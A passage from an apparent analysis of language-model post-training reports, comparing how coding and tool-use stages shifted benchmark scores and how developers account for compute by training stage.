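The choice of benchmarks limits what such tables can show. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that a math contest score rose from 47% to 70% over post-training, but its table of results by stage has no coding score. *K2-Horizon* (2026) traces how its largest model's behavior on Terminal-Bench 2.1 changed over training, which helps in understanding coding but doesn't measure transfer.

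Amazon's *Rufus-Air* gives more of the needed detail. Chang and colleagues report how two successive stages, one on general tool use and one on coding agents, changed scores that neither stage targeted:

| Test | Change during tool-use stage | Change during coding-agent stage |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | +2.2 | +2.3 |
| AIME 2026 (contest math) | +0.5 | −0.2 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | +1.4 | −0.5 |
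| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +3.0 | – |

Contest programming improved about as much after practice with tool use as after practice as a coding agent, while the coding-agent stage left math and instruction following roughly unchanged. We would expect this if skills transfer more easily to code than from it. But the changes are small enough to be noise, and Amazon cut the coding-agent stage short to save computing power.

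Every stage needs the same test procedure. The score on GPQA, a science benchmark, fell from 73.5% before an earlier stage of programming problems to 67.9% after it, but the two figures come from different evaluations, so the training may not have caused the whole drop. Another checkpoint scored 71.1% in one table and 73.4% in the next. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't track any one set of benchmarks through all the stages.

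Amazon also discloses that programming problems and coding-agent sessions made up 15% of the supervised fine-tuning examples but 35% of the text the model learned to produce. The shares differ because coding sessions are long. A developer could truthfully report either number, so computing power is a better measure. Fine-tuning took about 832 node-days (a node is a server with eight chips), more than any other stage whose computing use Amazon could account for.

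*Thomson* (2026) reports computing power by stage, using a method from the European Union's guidelines for its AI Act. The method counts the hardware, how long it ran and how fully the training used it. The report includes the 32 chips that graded answers during reinforcement learning. But a stage can mix many kinds of task, so developers would also have to break its total down by subject to show how much computing power went to code.

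The main weakness of this design is that the stages come one after another. A gain in contract review during a coding stage might depend on the tool-use stage before it, or might come from some other change made to the training at that point. A developer could check by saving the checkpoint from just before the coding stage and training a second copy without that stage.
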